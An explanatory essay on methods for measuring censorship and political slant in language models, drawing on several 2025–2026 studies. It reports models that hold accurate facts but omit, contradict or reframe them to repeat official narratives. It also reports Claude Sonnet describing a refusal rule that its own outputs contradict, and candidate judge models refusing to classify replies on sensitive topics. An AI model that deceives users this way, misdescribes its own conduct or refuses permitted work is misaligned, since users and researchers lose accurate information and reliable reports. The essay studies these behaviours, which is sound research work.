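An experimenter can count refusals using only a model's replies to sensitive questions. The rest of the policy is harder to measure, because a slanted or incomplete reply can have other causes. For example, the model may lack the relevant information or write poorly in the language of the question. The experimenter has to rule out such causes before attributing the reply to a policy.

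### From matched pairs to a policy effect

The experimenter starts with matched pairs of questions. Frank pairs Tiananmen Square with Kent State, Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent in the Second World War, and Tibet with Western Sahara. Both questions in a pair should be in the same language and equally provocative. Otherwise a model that deflects all accusations would seem to be deflecting because of the topic.

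The experimenter should next check that a probe can pick out the sensitive questions from a new set that also contains harmless questions about China, in every language the experiment will use. The model should also show that it knows the relevant facts by stating them in some other context, as GLM-Z1 did when it answered Frank's questions accurately in English. If the model fails this second check, it may not know the facts, or its policy may apply in every context the experimenter tried.

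The experimenter then scores all the replies, including those to the controls, on separate scales for accuracy, omission, framing and deflection. A single scale would hide too much, since a reply can state three correct facts, leave out the most important one and end by praising the government. On each scale, the policy effect in a given context is

policy effect = mean of [score(sensitive question) − score(matched control)]

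Suppose a model's Chinese replies contain 40% of the key facts for sensitive questions and 70% for the controls, and its English replies contain 80% and 85%. The policy effect on accuracy is −30 points in Chinese and −5 in English. Accuracy on sensitive questions is 40 points lower in Chinese than in English. The model's generally weaker Chinese, measured by the controls, accounts for 15 of those points, and the other 25 need a different explanation.

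In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) also varied context other than language, changing the information the models received about their users and running them with and without the software that lets a model act as an agent.

With open weights, the experimenter can also strengthen or weaken the model's representation of the topic in steps, as Frank did in Qwen3-8B, and score the replies at each step. Graded scores matter most for a model that never refuses, because its refusal rate could stay at zero even if the intervention turned propaganda into an accurate account.

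### Two models in opposite order

Frank's results for two Chinese models show how much depends on the choice of measure. On the reframing scale, 5 is the most slanted.

| | GLM-4-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of Chinese political questions | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Reframing, sensitive questions | 1.08 | 5.00 |
| Reframing, controls | about 1 | about 1 |
| Policy effect on reframing | about 0.1 | about 4 |

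Judged by refusals, GLM-4 is the more censored model. Judged by reframing, Qwen3.5-9B is, and its policy effect is the largest the scale allows.

Frank leaves refusals out of the reframing averages, which could flatter a model that refuses exactly the questions it would otherwise have slanted. That can't explain the reversal here. GLM-4's 1.08 fits twelve scores of 1 and one score of 2. If its three refusals had each scored 5, the average would have been

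(12×1 + 1×2 + 3×5) / 16 = 1.81

The AI judge thought two of Qwen3.5-9B's replies resembled refusals. Giving both a score of 1 lowers that model's average only to 4.5, so the two models still rank in the same order on reframing under the least favourable assumptions.

A bigger weakness is the lack of controls in Chinese. Frank scored 80 replies from each of nine models: 32 to sensitive questions in English, 32 to English controls, and 16 to sensitive questions in Chinese. The effect of about 4 therefore combines the effects of topic and language. CEIAS found that Chinese models sometimes bring party positions into Mandarin answers about other countries, so Qwen3.5-9B might score above 1 on a question in Chinese about Kent State, though it would have to score very high to close the gap with GLM-4.

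### How many questions are enough?

Zero refusals in 16 questions is weak evidence that a model never refuses. If a model refuses a share p of such questions, the probability that it answers 16 in a row is

(1 − p)^16

For p = 0.19, this is about 3%, which is unlikely but possible. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a percentage, gives a similar limit. When the count is zero, its upper end at 95% confidence is

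3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For n = 16, the upper limit is 19.4%, so Qwen3.5-9B's true refusal rate on such questions could be nearly one in five. GLM-4's three refusals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 43%, so the counts don't establish which model refuses more. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 73 questions without a refusal.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the 16 questions as independent. Frank asked two questions on each of eight topics. If a model always responds the same way to both questions on a topic, there are only eight independent observations, and the upper limit rises to 32%. Asking the same question a hundred times only shows how the model responds to that question.

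In Frank's screen of 46 models, several large differences shrank or reversed when the number of questions of each kind rose from eight to 32. The difference fell from 88 points to 9 for Kimi K2, from 75 to −3 for a version of DeepSeek V3, and from 61 to 0 for a MiniMax model, while it rose from −50 to +74 for Baidu's ERNIE. With only eight questions of each kind, a single changed reply could shift a model's result by 12.5 percentage points. Of the 38 models with usable data, 29 ended up within 10 points of zero and only four had a difference above 20.

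Chance alone is a poor explanation for the largest changes, although Frank attributes the collapse to noise. If Kimi K2's true difference were 9 points, two random sets of eight questions would produce a difference of 88 points less than one time in a thousand. The first eight questions were probably unrepresentative, or something else changed between the two screens.

The details of a request can affect results more than the variables an experiment is designed to compare. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political topics such as immigration and climate change. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it, and ten meant to be neutral. A probe trained on numerical summaries of the first two groups then placed the neutral passages on a line between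 them, so each model's neutral passages were compared with its own passages for and against the position.

The model, language and topic together accounted for only 12% of the variation in where the neutral passages fell. The other 88% was among passages with the same model, language and topic, whose prompts differed in genre, phrasing and the aspect of the topic they asked about. Language accounted for about five times as much variation as the choice of model.

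Some of the 88% is probably measurement error. On single passages, the probe's placements correlated with human ratings at only 0.31 to 0.37, while the human raters correlated with each other at 0.64. When averaged over topics, the probe's correlation with the humans rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. Even allowing for this error, one wording per language is far too few. One translation may also be too few. Amayuelas and colleagues used a single set of translated phrases and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a language from that of their wording in it.

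### Scoring replies against facts

Accuracy is the easiest scale to make concrete. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by listing facts for each of 90 questions on subjects that Chinese models censor.

They had GPT-4.1-mini, an American model that answers such questions freely, reply to each question 20 times. They split the replies into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had a different model verify them. This produced more than 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols people use to remember the Tiananmen protests, for example, the list includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man.

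An AI judge then decided whether each reply mentioned a fact, left it out or contradicted it. If a question has 20 facts and a reply mentions 6, contradicts 4 and omits 10, it scores 30% for accuracy, 20% for falsehood and 50% for omission. A reply that mentioned the same 6 facts and omitted the other 14 would be just as complete without misinforming the user.

The same list can test whether a model has the facts it leaves out. Over ten replies per question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking stated 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored subjects, it stated 73%. If the retrained model could still state everything the original did, then

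(73 − 26) / 73 = 64%

of the facts it could state had been missing from the original's replies. The training examples did not contain these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

Part of the increase may reflect fuller replies instead of more honest ones. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the replies more truthful, and longer replies can include more facts. Applying the same training and scoring to matched questions about other countries would show how much of the increase is specific to censored topics. Casademunt and colleagues did not include such controls.

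They also started with 960 questions and kept only the 100 that Qwen3-32B had answered least accurately, using 10 of those to tune their methods. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on the test questions. Because the questions were selected this way, the scores don't measure how often the models mislead people who ask about China in general. An experimenter who wants to measure that has to choose the questions before seeing any replies.

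Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could identify their own false replies. They showed each model its replies as if another model had written them, and asked it to classify them. The models did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Activation probes came close to this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but were less accurate in Qwen3-32B. The probes had learned from pairs of examples with the same model statement, differing only in whether the instruction asked for accurate or inaccurate information. Their success on censored subjects suggests that the models encode something about whether what they write is false.

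These tests left out replies whose honesty score conflicted with the list of facts. Such replies are probably the hardest to classify, so accuracy would likely be lower on an unfiltered set.

### Talking points, opposing sides and opinions

Evaluators can also compare a model's replies with a list of official claims instead of a list of facts. To calculate its "CCP alignment score", CAISI asks a model questions and averages the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the replies agree with. CAISI's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, such as 26% in Chinese, are these scores. In September 2025, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

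The two sets of scores can't be combined into a trend, because CAISI enlarged its list of questions and narratives in between. It updated the Kimi results in January 2026, but its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that May covered only capability and cost. A model could also score well on this measure by refusing to answer or by omitting the main facts, since neither kind of reply repeats talking points.

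In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which requires no list of facts, a model receives two requests that differ only in which side of a political issue they support, and an AI judge decides whether the model helped one side more. Amayuelas and colleagues applied this test to 12,318 pairs of passages from their experiment. The judge found unequal help in 14.5% of the pairs, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and always in the same direction for all 11 models.

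Refusals can't account for the pattern, because four of the models refused at most one of 6,720 requests and were still less even-handed on those three topics. But the score measures equal treatment, not openness or accuracy. The judge's instructions count declining both requests as even-handed, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A model that made equally false arguments for each side would also get a perfect score.

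The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) combines several of these approaches. Researchers asked ten models for flyers and satirical poems, for opinions, and for content that justified or satirised violence. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities and five that do not. The researchers repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 replies.

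Their definition of refusal was broader than usual. They counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral, because the user had asked for criticism. The refusal rates of 34% and 14% therefore include some replies that a keyword search would have missed.

The opinion questions show more clearly what a refusal count can miss. The researchers asked the models for a yes or no on whether a leader or government had done a good job, whether people should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The models avoided a clear answer to 41% of these questions for each group of places. When they did answer, the odds of saying there were no good reasons to protest were about 5.5 times as high for the restrictive places. The models were also less likely to recommend supporting those governments.

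The size of the protest effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 22.7. Models that rarely declined also had more influence on the result, since only clear answers counted. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave 60 answers about China, all favourable.

### When the judge is wrong

Nearly all these measures rely on an AI judge, and judges make different kinds of mistakes. In Frank's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 43 of 96 replies as evasive. A human reviewer agreed on only 14 of these and considered most of the other 29 partly factual or accurate. The reviewer labelled about 15 replies as evasive in total, so by this reviewer's labels, nearly all of Gemini's errors were false positives.

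The main judge used by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, had the opposite fault and missed more than half of the reframed replies. An experimenter can correct a count by using the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies on which humans agree, here 86%) and its recall (the share of all such replies that it flags, here 44%):

estimated true count = number flagged × precision / recall

For Frank's judge, this gives 43 × 0.33 / 0.93, or about 15, a third of the original count. For Yang and colleagues' judge, it roughly doubles the number flagged. The studies used different judges, instructions and categories, so neither study's error rate applies to the other. The estimate for Yang and colleagues is also rough because it comes from 200 replies.

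Subtracting the control score removes only errors that affect both questions equally. If a judge rates every reply half a point too high, the policy effect stays the same, but any false alarms that occur only on replies about China remain in the result. Missed cases shrink the measured difference even when the judge misses the same share in both groups. Suppose a model reframes 40% of its replies to sensitive questions and 10% of its replies to controls, and the judge detects 44% of the reframed replies in each group, with no false alarms. The measured rates are then 17.6% and 4.4%, so the difference falls from 30 points to about 13, although the first rate is still four times the second.

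A human check should therefore include replies to the controls and replies in every language tested. A second AI judge is also useful, mainly as a warning that results may depend on the judge. Amayuelas and colleagues had three AI judges from different developers grade the same pairs for even-handedness. The judges agreed on which topics were worst and which direction the models leaned, but the share of pairs they rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, so the strictest judge found unequal treatment five times as often as the most lenient. Frank screened 20 models as possible judges, and several refused to classify replies about topics that are sensitive in China.

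Reviewers agree more when the questions are narrow. The Oversight Board's researchers wrote separate criteria for each kind of request, such as whether a poem mentioned at least one negative trait or action of its target. On 390 replies not used to develop the automatic classifiers, human reviewers agreed almost perfectly (0.964, where 1 is complete agreement), and the classifiers matched their decisions 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues' experts reached only 0.39 when judging reframing. Where possible, experimenters should break framing down into questions like the one about the poem.

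### Fair controls and political assumptions

Similar events can differ in how much is known about them. The National Guard killed four students at Kent State, and those deaths are fully documented. Nobody has established how many people died around Tiananmen Square, and estimates vary enormously. A model that gives an exact number for Kent State and a cautious range for Tiananmen may simply be accurate. A model's training data will also contain more conflicting text about Xinjiang than about the internment of Japanese Americans, because the Chinese government disputes most accounts of Xinjiang, while the US government has formally apologised for the internment.

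Scoring each reply against its own list of facts solves part of this problem. Another remedy is to put the same questions to models that have no known policy on the topic, and subtract the policy effect measured in them. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with politically sensitive pictures and less sensitive ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao.

| Models | Reframed, sensitive pictures | Reframed, less sensitive pictures | Difference |
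|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 18.4% | 3.5% | 14.8 points |
| Other | 5.9% | 0.4% | 5.5 points |

The second row suggests that about 5.5 points may come from the subjects themselves or from training text that all the models share. That leaves about 9.3 points specific to the Chinese models, but with a second AI judge this remainder was only 4.7 points and no longer statistically significant. The pictures were not matched one to one, and the subtraction treats the other models as neutral, although they may be slanted too.

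The scale can contain a political view. Ozerov counts a reply as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Ozerov states this openly, so readers can judge the scores for themselves. But an official position can be true. A model that agrees with the Chinese government that poverty in the country has fallen dramatically is not necessarily following a policy of censorship.

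Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this by listing the expected facts for each picture in advance. A reply that agreed with Beijing but kept to those facts did not count as reframed. They also told the judge that a balanced tone did not excuse advancing an official narrative, an instruction that leaves room for interpretation.

The Oversight Board's coding of opinions raises a similar issue because it counted "no, there are no good reasons to protest" as favourable to the government. Of these answers, 57% of those about restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% of those about permissive places. Many may therefore reflect a policy of concern for the user's safety rather than one of defending the government.

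CAISI has a political stake in its results. It is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. That is a reason for the questions and the list of talking points to be public, though it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

Amayuelas and colleagues' neutral-point measure avoids most of these choices. Swapping the labels "for" and "against" changes only the sign of the scores, so the researchers don't have to decide which side is right, but the measure can't detect a false statement. An experimenter who wants to measure censorship has to say what the truth is, and the most defensible way to do this is to report results for factual questions and questions of value separately.

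### Models without open weights

Most of this procedure requires only questions and replies, so it works on closed models. The experimenter can vary the language, the topic and the description of the user, score the replies against facts, and check whether replies in one context include information that is omitted in another.

Chinese can be written in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, or Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked popular models the same questions in both. The words and grammar were identical, so translation could not explain a difference in the answers. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese in recent years, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described camps,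 surveillance and genocide.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether text had passed through Chinese censorship, and it was 91% accurate. Using it, they found signs of censorship bias in every model they tested. They attribute the bias to censored text in the training data, which is the learned-content hypothesis, but the comparison alone can't rule out a policy that responds to the characters. To find out whether the question or the reply matters more, they also asked questions in English and requested answers in one script or the other.

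Probes require access to a model's activations. Without it, the nearest substitute is to ask the model to classify whether the question is sensitive or whether its own reply is false. A correct classification is good evidence that the information is available to the model, but an incorrect one may only reflect the same policy. The form of the request also matters. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, its answer was yes more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

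Asking a model to explain its policy is even less useful. Claude Sonnet refused to write a protest flyer about the Turkish president and told the Oversight Board's researchers that its rule applied "to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers they requested about King Charles. Users get the measured policy effect, which contradicts the stated rule.

Outsiders also can't be sure which system they are measuring. The Oversight Board's researchers switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, but they couldn't see what else the developers had placed around the models. Their results describe particular versions in March 2026, queried only in English. A tester who finds a large policy effect in a closed model can't tell whether it comes from the weights, hidden instructions or a filter that rewrites the reply.
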